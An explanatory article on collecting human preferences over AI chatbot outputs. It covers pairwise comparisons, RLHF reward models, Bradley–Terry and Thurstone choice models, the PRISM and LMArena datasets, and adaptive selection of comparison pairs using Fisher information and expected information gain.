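# Eliciting human preferences over AI outputs with adaptive pairwise comparisons and feature decomposition

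## Why people are asked to compare AI outputs

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them questions. Developers of AI systems do this often because the quality of a chatbot's reply depends largely on what its users want. Much of this work uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called the rater, sees two outputs (responses an AI system produced for the same prompt) and says which is better. The rater may be a paid annotator or someone using the system for their own purposes.

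Suppose a user asks whether it's safe to eat rice that sat on the kitchen counter overnight. One output, about 120 words long, first says that it depends on several things, such as how warm the kitchen was. It then mentions the usual advice to chill rice soon after cooking, notes that plenty of people have eaten such rice without falling ill, and suggests that anyone who is pregnant, elderly or unsure may prefer to discard it. The other output is eighteen words long: "No. Throw it out. Bacteria that survive cooking can make a toxin overnight, and reheating doesn't destroy it." Both lean toward throwing the rice out, but they differ in length, hedging and directness.

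Most people could probably say within seconds which of two AI responses they prefer, but far fewer could write down the rule behind the choice, such as how many points to deduct for each extra sentence or add for a useful caveat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for goals like this, which people can recognise but can't specify. The paper gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer who tries to define good scrambling in terms of the robot's sensors will often get behaviour that raises the score without satisfying anybody. The researchers instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each judgement typically took three to five seconds, and about an hour of them was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some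 domains, the researchers found that people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

Scores are also hard to compare because each rater uses their own scale. Two people who both like the short output about rice may give it a 6 and a 9. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website, later renamed LMArena, where visitors see outputs from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. They chose votes over scores because they saw no practical way to get so many strangers to follow one grading rubric.

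One person's scale can also shift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million LMArena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Besides picking a winner or calling a tie, voters could declare both outputs bad. That verdict is absolute because it compares the outputs with the voter's own standard instead of with each other. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise also appeared within individual voters, so changes in who voted can't fully explain it. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend in 2024. A "bad" verdict therefore measured something different in 2024 than in 2023, while "better than" seems to have kept its meaning, at least over the seven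 and a half months of 2024 in the data.

### What a choice leaves out

Comparisons provide this stability but limited information. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots, points out that a single comparison carries at most one bit, which is as much as a fair coin toss reveals. Ten comparisons can therefore separate at most 1,024 possibilities, and fewer when the results are predictable. If nine in ten raters would pick the short output about rice, for example, the next vote provides only about 0.47 bits. But people also struggle to choose consistently between two options that seem nearly equal.

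A vote also doesn't record how strong the preference is or the reason for it. A rater who finds the short output slightly better casts the same vote as one who can't stand the long output. Someone who picks the short output may like brevity, or may not mind length and just want a plain "no" at the start, and we can't tell which from this one pair.

Ratings can show how strongly a person prefers one output to another, which a simple choice doesn't record. Partly for this reason, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to rate each output on a slider. They also chose ratings because an analyst can convert them into rankings but can't do the reverse. If a rater gives the short output 61 and the long one 58, for example, an analyst can reduce this to "short over long". They acknowledged two drawbacks. Using a slider is more demanding, which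 adds noise to each person's answers, and one person's 61 is hard to compare with another's. For training, rankings have become common practice, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Raters could also say what they want changed. Hirota and colleagues let people tell a robot to move faster or to keep farther from the stove. In their user studies, this took less time than comparisons and raised subjective scores by 23.9% on average, which is an argument against relying on comparisons alone. But the system first had to learn what such phrases refer to from pairs of movements with a description of how they differed. Spoken feedback also helps only with wishes that people can put into words, and comparisons are useful mainly where people can't.

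### What the choices are for

The best-known use of these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model (a system that generates text) that can already follow instructions, and collect raters' choices between its outputs. They use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that tends to be higher for outputs the raters preferred. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score well. Because no human has to read the new outputs, a limited number of judgements can guide a much larger amount of training.

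OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method widely known. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of four outputs contains six of them. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults, which also describes the longer output about rice.

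RLHF is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's account, developers first teach a model the question-and-answer format, then use RLHF and related methods for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and use a separate kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can verify the result. To show how much the format of an answer can vary, he gives two replies to a question about sleeping better: one plain sentence from an early model, and a richer reply with headings, numbered tips and a closing rule of thumb. Whether the richer reply is an improvement depends on the reader, but the reward model is trained only on the raters' choices. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best, and warns that developers can optimise against it too hard. A bias toward longer answers is one known complication.

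Human judgements are also slow to gather. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as a critical bottleneck of the method, so it makes sense to choose carefully which pairs raters compare.

Comparisons are used to rank models as well as to train them. In the last week of November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the LMArena tables, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 ± 5. Those ranges overlap, so it was not yet clear from the votes which model people prefer.

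Comparisons can also be used to tailor a model to one person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated outputs two years earlier and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to each participant's own earlier ratings did better than a generic one, but only slightly better than a model tuned to everyone's ratings together, so the case for personal tuning is still weak.

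Finally, an analyst can use recorded preferences to check what a model would learn from a dataset. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that length, formatting and refusal language in the PRISM data were tied to ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities a survey had asked people about, such as factuality and helpfulness. A developer who trains on such ratings may unintentionally teach a model to favor those surface properties.

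### The working parts

Getting from a pile of choices to a usable account of what people value takes several pieces of machinery.

A choice model uses recorded comparisons to estimate a latent utility for each output, an unobserved number for how much a rater values it. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two utilities determines the odds of the choice. A selection rule uses the current estimates and their uncertainty to determine which pair to show next. A method for recovering structure uses many judgements, either choices by many raters or answers about which outputs are alike, to find a small number of dimensions on which the outputs or the raters differ. A method for naming features uses the choices and the texts themselves to identify properties such as length or hedging, each with a weight for how strongly it shifts the odds of being preferred.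 A check on the rater measures how often one person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions.

In the rice example, one vote for the short output shows only that its utility was probably the higher of the two for that rater. Learning whether the rater preferred it for its brevity or its directness requires pairs in which one output is shorter and the other more direct, such as a short output that hedges and a long one that opens with a flat "no". The rater's consistency also needs to be checked, because people contradict themselves, which limits how well their choices can be predicted. If a rater picks the short output on Monday and the long one on Friday, a fixed prediction can be right about only one of those choices.

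### PRISM and LMArena

Two public sources supply much of the evidence on how ordinary people judge AI outputs, and they have nearly opposite strengths.

PRISM, a dataset from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific in November and December 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then had up to about six conversations, some on any topic, some on their values and some on a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model.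 The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated outputs.

PRISM's ratings are easy to turn into comparisons because the same person rated several outputs for the same prompt. The dataset also includes unusually detailed information about the raters. They lean toward white, Western and educated people, and all of them wrote in English. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, so that length wouldn't confound the ratings and participants would have less to read. Models didn't always comply, and the median output had 57 words in the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed for *Abstract Priorities*, but the long output about rice would have been well over the limit. PRISM therefore probably understates how much length varies in everyday use.

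LMArena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, and in January 2026 it was renamed Arena (2026), though LMArena remains the less ambiguous name. A visitor types any prompt, reads two outputs side by side and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it directly. The site picks the pair and directs more votes to models that are close in strength.

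By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, according to *$100M in eight months* by Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive. The company also sells evaluations to AI developers, including labs whose models it ranks.

LMArena's data contains little information about individual raters. The public log behind the study of rising standards holds about 1.8 million votes, but it identifies voters only by a code derived from a network address and omits the text of prompts and outputs. Early figures also imply an average of fewer than three votes per user. PRISM participants typically held six conversations, which is more but still few. With so few answers from each person, individual tastes are far harder to estimate than the average taste of a crowd.

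## Turning choices into a scale of value

If raters pick output A over output B 95% of the time, but pick A over output C only 55% of the time, then B is probably further below A than C is. Choice models turn percentages like these into distances on a scale. This works only because raters are somewhat inconsistent. If they always chose the better output, however small the gap, their choices would show only the order of the outputs.

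### Values that fluctuate

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen varies from one viewing to the next, following a bell curve whose centre is the specimen's place on the scale. When comparing two specimens, the person chooses the one that seems better at that moment. The method needs no answer key because, as Thurstone explained in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, it does not use percentages of correct judgments.

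In its general form, the law is

u_A − u_B = z × √(d_A² + d_B² − 2·r·d_A·d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are the positions of the two items, d_A and d_B are the spreads (standard deviations) of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. z comes from the share of trials that A wins, and is 0 when A wins half of them and about 1 when A wins 84%. r may be positive because a generous mood raises both items at once, or negative because a very good item makes its neighbour look worse.

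Analysts have to simplify because a separate r for every pair would leave more unknowns than observations. The simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, assumes that the fluctuations are independent and all have the same spread, which also serves as the unit. The formula then becomes u_A − u_B = 1.414 × z. Thurstone considered this good enough for rather coarse scaling. Equal spreads are also a doubtful assumption for AI outputs. The same person may find the long, hedged answer about leftover rice careful one day and evasive the next, while "Throw it out" is less open to interpretation. Extra fluctuation pushes choice rates toward 50%, so Case V would make the gap between the two answers look smaller than it is.

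### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on AI uses a close relative that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments. In this model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a utility difference of 0, about 0.73 for a difference of 1 and about 0.95 for a difference of 3. Equivalently, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Thurstone's account of fluctuating values still applies, with a slightly different curve in place of the bell curve.

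The formula uses only differences in utility, so these are all we can learn from votes. Adding 100 to every utility changes none of the predictions. In a reward model, each prompt has its own zero point, because raters only compare outputs that answer the same prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about rice and 2 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the answer about rice is better. The noise sets the unit, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring output. LMArena stretches this scale so that 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. The seven points between the two leading Gemini models in November 2026 correspond to a win rate of about 51% for the higher-rated one.

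To estimate the utilities, we look for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all votes, of the probability the model gave to the output that won. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij · log σ(u_i − u_j)

where w_ij is the number of times output i beat output j. The slope of ℓ with respect to one output's utility equals the number of comparisons that output won minus the number it should have won according to the current utilities. A program therefore raises the utility of every output that won more often than expected, lowers the others, and repeats this until the totals match. Once we fix one utility at zero, ℓ has at most one peak, so the starting values don't matter. Developers train reward models on the same quantity, but they adjust the parameters of a neural network instead of a list of utilities.

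The procedure fails if an output has won all its comparisons, because its best-fitting utility is then infinite. It also fails if no output in one set has been compared with any output in another, because the votes then can't determine how the two sets compare. A mild penalty on large utilities gives finite answers in both cases, though in the second the penalty alone determines how the sets compare. The order of the votes doesn't affect ℓ, which is an advantage over the Elo method from chess, where scores are updated after every game. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Elo can give different ratings when the same results are replayed in another order.

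### An example with three outputs

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 trials, B beats C in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. To predict how often A would beat C, both models add the gap in value between A and B to the gap between B and C, then convert the sum to a probability. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the counterpart of σ.

| | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
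|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1.414 × 0.842 ≈ 1.19 |
| Gap between B and C | ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 | 1.414 × 0.253 ≈ 0.36 |
| Gap between A and C | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Chance that A beats C | σ(ln 6) = 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | Φ(1.55/1.414) ≈ 0.863 |

The choice between the two models makes little difference here, much less than the number of votes does. With only 20 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the Bradley–Terry prediction runs from about 45% to 98%.

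Now suppose raters also compare A with C ten times, and A wins only five. This could be chance, or it could mean that one number per output isn't enough. When we refit the Bradley–Terry model to all 30 votes, it predicts that A beats B 67% of the time and C 63% of the time. Raters actually chose A over B 80% of the time and over C 50% of the time. The fit also puts C slightly above B, even though B won six of their ten comparisons, because C has nine wins in total and B has eight.

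If the model were true, a mismatch at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time, so 30 votes are too few to tell whether the model is wrong. If the same percentages came from 100 votes per pair, a mismatch this large would occur only about once in a million times under the model, and we would have to conclude that no three utilities can describe these choices.

### Utility as a weighted sum of features

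A list of utilities covers only the outputs that raters have seen. To predict choices between new ones, analysts describe each output by its features and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

Each x is the amount of one feature in the output, and each w is that feature's weight. Bradley–Terry then becomes a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B are the sum of each feature's weight times the difference between A and B in that feature.

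For example, suppose a rater has invented weights of −0.5 for every 100 words, −0.3 for every hedge and +0.8 for opening with a direct answer. The long output about rice has 120 words and three hedges, so its utility is −0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5. The short one has 18 words, no hedges and a direct opening, so its utility is −0.09 + 0.8 = 0.71. The gap of 2.21 implies that this rater picks the short output about 90% of the time. If two outputs differ only in how they open, the odds that the rater picks the direct one are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1.

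The final step of a typical reward model works the same way. A neural network turns the text into a long list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Unlike length or hedging, these numbers don't have names.

A weighted sum also gives each feature a single weight, so if a rater likes brevity in answers to simple questions but not in essays, the weight for length will average the two preferences. An analyst can fix this by adding a feature that combines length with the type of question, but only after suspecting the problem. No number of votes can separate the effects of features that always change together, such as length and hedging when hedging increases in proportion to length.

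In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. In the linear model, it depends on how much the compared pairs differ along the combination of features where they differ least. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them on the same general-purpose questions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets with low connectivity to the test questions were 74% and 75% accurate. A model trained on a dataset with more than four times their connectivity reached 78%, even though that dataset's typical gaps in utility were smaller. A handful of datasets is weak evidence, but the results suggest that accuracy depends on which pairs raters see as well as how many.

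### When one number per output isn't enough

Both Bradley–Terry and Case V imply stochastic transitivity. Under the weak form, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the strong form, A's win rate against C must also be at least the larger of the other two win rates. The example in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A ties with C violates both forms. The strong form requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time, but A wins only 50%. The example violates the weak form because C ties with A and A beats B, so C should beat B at least half the time, but it does so only 40% of the time.

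Even the weak form can fail for a reasonable person. Suppose A is the most accurate output and the second shortest, B is the warmest and the second most accurate, and C is the shortest and the second warmest. A rater who prefers whichever output is better on more of these qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the rater makes each of these choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utilities are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair, missing the cycle in the rater's choices.

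Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that circles can also appear when a rater's standards shift during a session. They add that people sometimes have no settled preference, so they gave participants an "I don't know" option. Without one, an undecided rater has to guess, and the model counts the guess as an ordinary vote. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't eliminate circles, since researchers have found nontransitive preferences in language models too.

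Bradley–Terry also assumes that the odds between two outputs don't depend on which other outputs are available, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. This assumption matters when raters choose from more than two outputs, as they did for InstructGPT and PRISM. Suppose half of all raters prefer the short output about rice and half prefer the long one. If we add a near-copy of the long output, its supporters will probably split between the two versions, so the short output will get 50% of the choices and each long one 25%. The odds of short against long have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. An analyst who treated these choices as ordinary pairwise wins would conclude that the short output was better by 0.69 units.

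Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference data fit a Bradley–Terry model only if we can give each output a positive number such that, for every compared pair, the odds that one output is preferred to the other equal the ratio of their numbers. Drawing the winning and losing outputs for each prompt independently produces such data. If someone wrote the winner by editing the loser, the model may not fit.

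They also prove that when the data don't fit, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compared it. More data can't remove the remaining error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the researchers recovered the best-fitting utilities about equally well whether or not the data followed the model, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data didn't follow it and 2.8 when they did.

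Because of this weighting, the choice of which pairs to show can decide the ranking when the model is wrong. In the earlier example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A and C are even. With 100 votes each on A–B and B–C, the fit ranks B above C if A–C has fewer than 50 votes, and C above B if it has more, even though the raters' tendencies are the same in both cases.

### One scale for many raters

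Thurstone thought his law could apply to a group of people, provided the group wasn't "split in some curious way". Raters of AI outputs are often split by ordinary differences in preference. Suppose 60% like plain answers and 40% like thorough ones. Output A is the short answer about rice, C is the long one, and B is a compromise that says no with one caveat. The first group's utilities are 0.4 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. The second group's are −3 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C.

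| Pair | Raters who like plain answers | Raters who like thorough answers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 40% | 95% | 62% |
| B preferred to C | 95% | 40% | 73% |
| A preferred to C | 97% | 3% | 59% |

A pooled model ranks the outputs B, A, C. The first group's order is A, B, C, and the second group's is C, B, A, so the pooled ranking belongs to neither. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that fitting one model to such a population creates a "mythical user". In this case the mythical user gives sensible advice: B also has the highest average utility, and a developer who can offer only one answer should probably choose it. (Models with personal weights could give each group its favourite.)

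Pooling can also pick the wrong output. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B by 1 unit, so each picks A 73% of the time, while the other 30% prefer B by 4 units and pick A only 2% of the time. Overall, A wins about 52% of the votes, but its average utility is 0.5 units lower than B's. This happens because σ flattens out for large gaps, so stronger preferences add little to the vote count.

Gölz and colleagues show that no analysis can fully repair this if each person votes only once. In their model, utilities range from 0 to 1. If raters pick the option they value more 99.3% of the time when the two utilities differ by 1, then for any method there is some population in which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average utility. This is a worst case, and methods may do much better on real populations.

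*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each person must judge the same pair on the same task before we can rank AI models by average utility. In the example with strong feelings, a single vote per person can't distinguish the divided population from one in which everyone very slightly prefers A. Two votes per person can, because people give the same answer twice about 71% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

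Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is both necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that we need to detect. The obvious method of estimating each person's utility gap and averaging the estimates can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. The estimates have to stay within the allowed range, so for people with extreme preferences they can be wrong in only one direction, and averaging over more people doesn't cancel the error. Aiyer and Shao correct for this bias. They also give a method that picks the number of repeats at random. In one set of simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average.

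These results are encouraging, but they assume that repeated answers are independent and that everyone's answers are equally noisy. A person who remembers their last answer may repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong. LMArena also falls far short of the requirement, since its early data averaged fewer than three votes per user. Its scores are best read as a summary of how often models win rather than how much people value them.

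### When ratings add information

Because the zero point is arbitrary, comparisons can't show whether the better of two outputs is any good. They also can't show how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Two people may agree on the better output for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would make identical choices but want different models, so no method that uses only their choices can satisfy both.

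Bradley–Terry estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, so it can give similar scores to preferences with very different stakes. Nearly everyone would choose an output without an obvious spelling mistake over the same output with it, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, though the medical choice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one vote per pair, which can't show how consistently people choose between those two outputs.

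Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse output with the better one, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. To test the benefit, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. That is a worthwhile improvement for little extra effort, although real models differ on far more than three prompts.

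Graded choices are a milder version of the same idea. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters say whether one output is slightly, moderately or significantly better than another. The method estimates how large the gap in utility between the outputs must be for raters to give each answer, so the analyst doesn't have to decide that "significantly" counts for, say, three times as much as "slightly".

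Ratings of single outputs can also contribute to the same scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, whose utility they estimate along with the others. In their basic simulations with 100 items, it made little difference whether the budget went to ratings, comparisons or both. A mixture did better when accuracy mattered most for the best items, a few items were far better than the rest, each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and early ratings determined which items to compare. In one such simulation, the correlation between estimated and true utilities, weighted toward the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. Results were about equally good with anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget going to comparisons. The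 ratings ruled out the poor items, and comparisons then separated the good ones, whose ratings might bunch near the top.

Evidence from people gives less support to the assumption about how long judgements take. In a study with 360 participants, written up in 2022 and published in October 2026, Ou and colleagues found that rating one text summary took about as long as choosing between two, and rating one image took longer than choosing between two. They recommend a third format, in which people rank several options and place them closer together or further apart. This captures some of the strength of a preference, but each screen takes longer.

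Ratings are also useful only while the rater's neutral point stays the same. On LMArena, the share of "both bad" votes grew for pairs of models that hadn't changed, which suggests that raters' neutral points shift over time. If a statistical model used one neutral point for the whole period, stricter rating would be counted as worse outputs. It would need a separate estimate for each stretch of time, and ideally for each rater.

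## Choosing the next comparison

A hundred outputs for one prompt make 4,950 possible pairs, and we would learn very little from comparing most of them. If a rater has already rejected a long, hedged answer about leftover rice three times in favor of short, direct ones, we can guess the result of comparing it with another short, direct answer. Adaptive selection uses earlier judgments to choose the next comparison, so that raters spend their time on comparisons whose results we can't yet predict.

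### One turn of the loop

Suppose a rater's utility is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights for length, hedging and a direct opening. To choose the next comparison, an adaptive program starts with a probability distribution over these weights, which represents its current estimate and the uncertainty in it. The program can store this distribution as a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and spread, or as a few hundred sample sets of weights, each describing a rater who might have given the answers so far.

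The program then needs candidate pairs, which may come from a pool of existing outputs or be newly generated. A scoring rule gives each pair a number for how useful its answer would be, and the rater sees the pair with the highest score. After the answer, the program updates its distribution with Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability of a set of weights w before the answer, and P(answer | w) is the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer if w were correct. Sets of weights under which the answer was likely become more probable, and the others become less probable. The program then starts another turn, unless it has used up its budget or no remaining question is worth the rater's time.

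Most methods choose one question at a time because planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn from people's choices between movements. They showed that, even in the worst case, choosing each question by information gain and asking about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible plan is enough to obtain at least 90% of the information that plan would provide.

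### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer can pin down the weights. One comparison contributes

p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first output, x is the list of feature differences between the two outputs, and xxᵀ is the matrix of products of those differences. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.09 when p = 0.9. For the same feature differences, an evenly matched pair therefore provides almost three times as much information as a lopsided one.

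But the information also depends on the square of the feature differences. Suppose two outputs differ in only one feature, whose weight is 1. If they differ by 0.1, the rater is nearly undecided (p = 0.52), but the information is only 0.0025. A difference of 1 gives p = 0.73 and information of 0.20. The information peaks at 0.44 when the difference is 2.4 and p is 0.92, then falls because the answer becomes too predictable. So if we can choose how much the outputs differ, the best pair for learning a weight is far from evenly matched.

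With several features, the contributions add up to a matrix, and we need one number to compare possible additions. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie. (A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal design improves the least certain combination of them.) Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, gives a convenient formula for how much one more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant:

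log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx)

Σ is the current covariance matrix of the weights, and xᵀΣx is the variance of our estimate of the utility gap between the two outputs.

For example, suppose our estimates have a variance of 0.2 for the weight on length and 1 for the weight on directness. An evenly matched pair that differs by one unit of length scores log(1 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05. A pair that differs by one unit of directness, where we expect the rater to pick the direct output 90% of the time, scores log(1 + 0.09 × 1) ≈ 0.09. The second question is better, even though its answer is more predictable, because we know less about directness. As answers reduce the variance for directness, questions about length become competitive, so the rule spreads questions across features without a separate instruction.

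The formula uses p, which depends on the weights we are trying to learn. Programs calculate p from the current estimate of those weights, so the scores are least reliable at the start.

### Uncertainty and information

Uncertainty sampling is a simpler rule that picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. We can measure this kind of uncertainty in bits with the entropy function

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

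which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. The trouble is that a prediction of 50% can mean either that we don't know what the rater likes or that the rater has no preference between these two outputs.

To separate the two cases, suppose a rater is equally likely to be someone who likes brief answers or someone who likes thorough ones. Query 1 shows the short and long answers about rice. Query 2 shows two versions of the short answer that differ by a comma.

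| | Chance of picking the first output if the rater likes brevity | Chance if the rater likes thoroughness | Prediction in advance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling scores the two queries equally. Expected information gain, which is how much we expect an answer to reduce our uncertainty about the rater, does not:

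EIG = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Both averages run over the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The first term is our uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the rater's weights. The difference is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for Query 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for Query 2. We can check the first result with Bayes' rule. Either answer to Query 1 moves the probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10, so our uncertainty about the rater falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47.

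Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues popularised this form of the calculation in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). The direct method computes the updated distribution for each possible answer to each candidate pair and measures the remaining uncertainty, which takes two updates per pair. Their version uses only the current distribution. They called the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours pairs for which individual hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions. They also point out that rules based on total uncertainty can repeatedly select the questions with the noisiest answers.

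Robotics researchers found a similar fault in volume removal, a rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice gets the best possible score under this rule, even though the answer can't reveal anything. The rule had worked in practice only because optimisation programs tended to get stuck on other, more useful pairs. In a less extreme example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can judge such a small difference. Information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score, and people in the researchers' user study found its questions easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal.

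D-optimal design also avoids Query 2, because x is nearly zero. If the distribution stays close to a bell curve, the expected information gain in natural units is about half the D-optimal score, so the two rules often agree. Information gain is more useful when the distribution has several separate peaks, as it does here with two kinds of rater, because a single mean and covariance matrix describe such a distribution poorly.

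### When to stop

Repeating Query 1 provides less and less information as long as the answers agree. After one answer, asking again provides 0.21 bits, provided the rater answers afresh instead of remembering. If the two answers agree, a third would provide only 0.03 bits. If they conflict, we are back at 50:50, and a third would provide 0.53 bits again.

Bıyık and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stop when no question has a positive result. If we set the penalty for the rater's effort at 0.1 bits per question, we would stop after two matching answers but continue after two conflicting ones. The penalty could also be larger for comparisons that are slow or hard to interpret, so that we ask them only when we expect to learn more from them.

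The theory doesn't determine how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests the rule in four robot environments, with a penalty on each question that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature. The researchers first used 100 simulated users to set the penalty at a level where learning had levelled off. The rule then stopped close to the best moment in all four environments, but this test also used simulated users, so it didn't account for boredom.

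### Looking for good outputs

Sometimes the goal is to find a good output rather than to estimate the weights accurately. Someone choosing a reply to send, for example, would rather not read several poor ones just to make the estimates more precise. Bandit rules suit this situation. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while paying for every pull.

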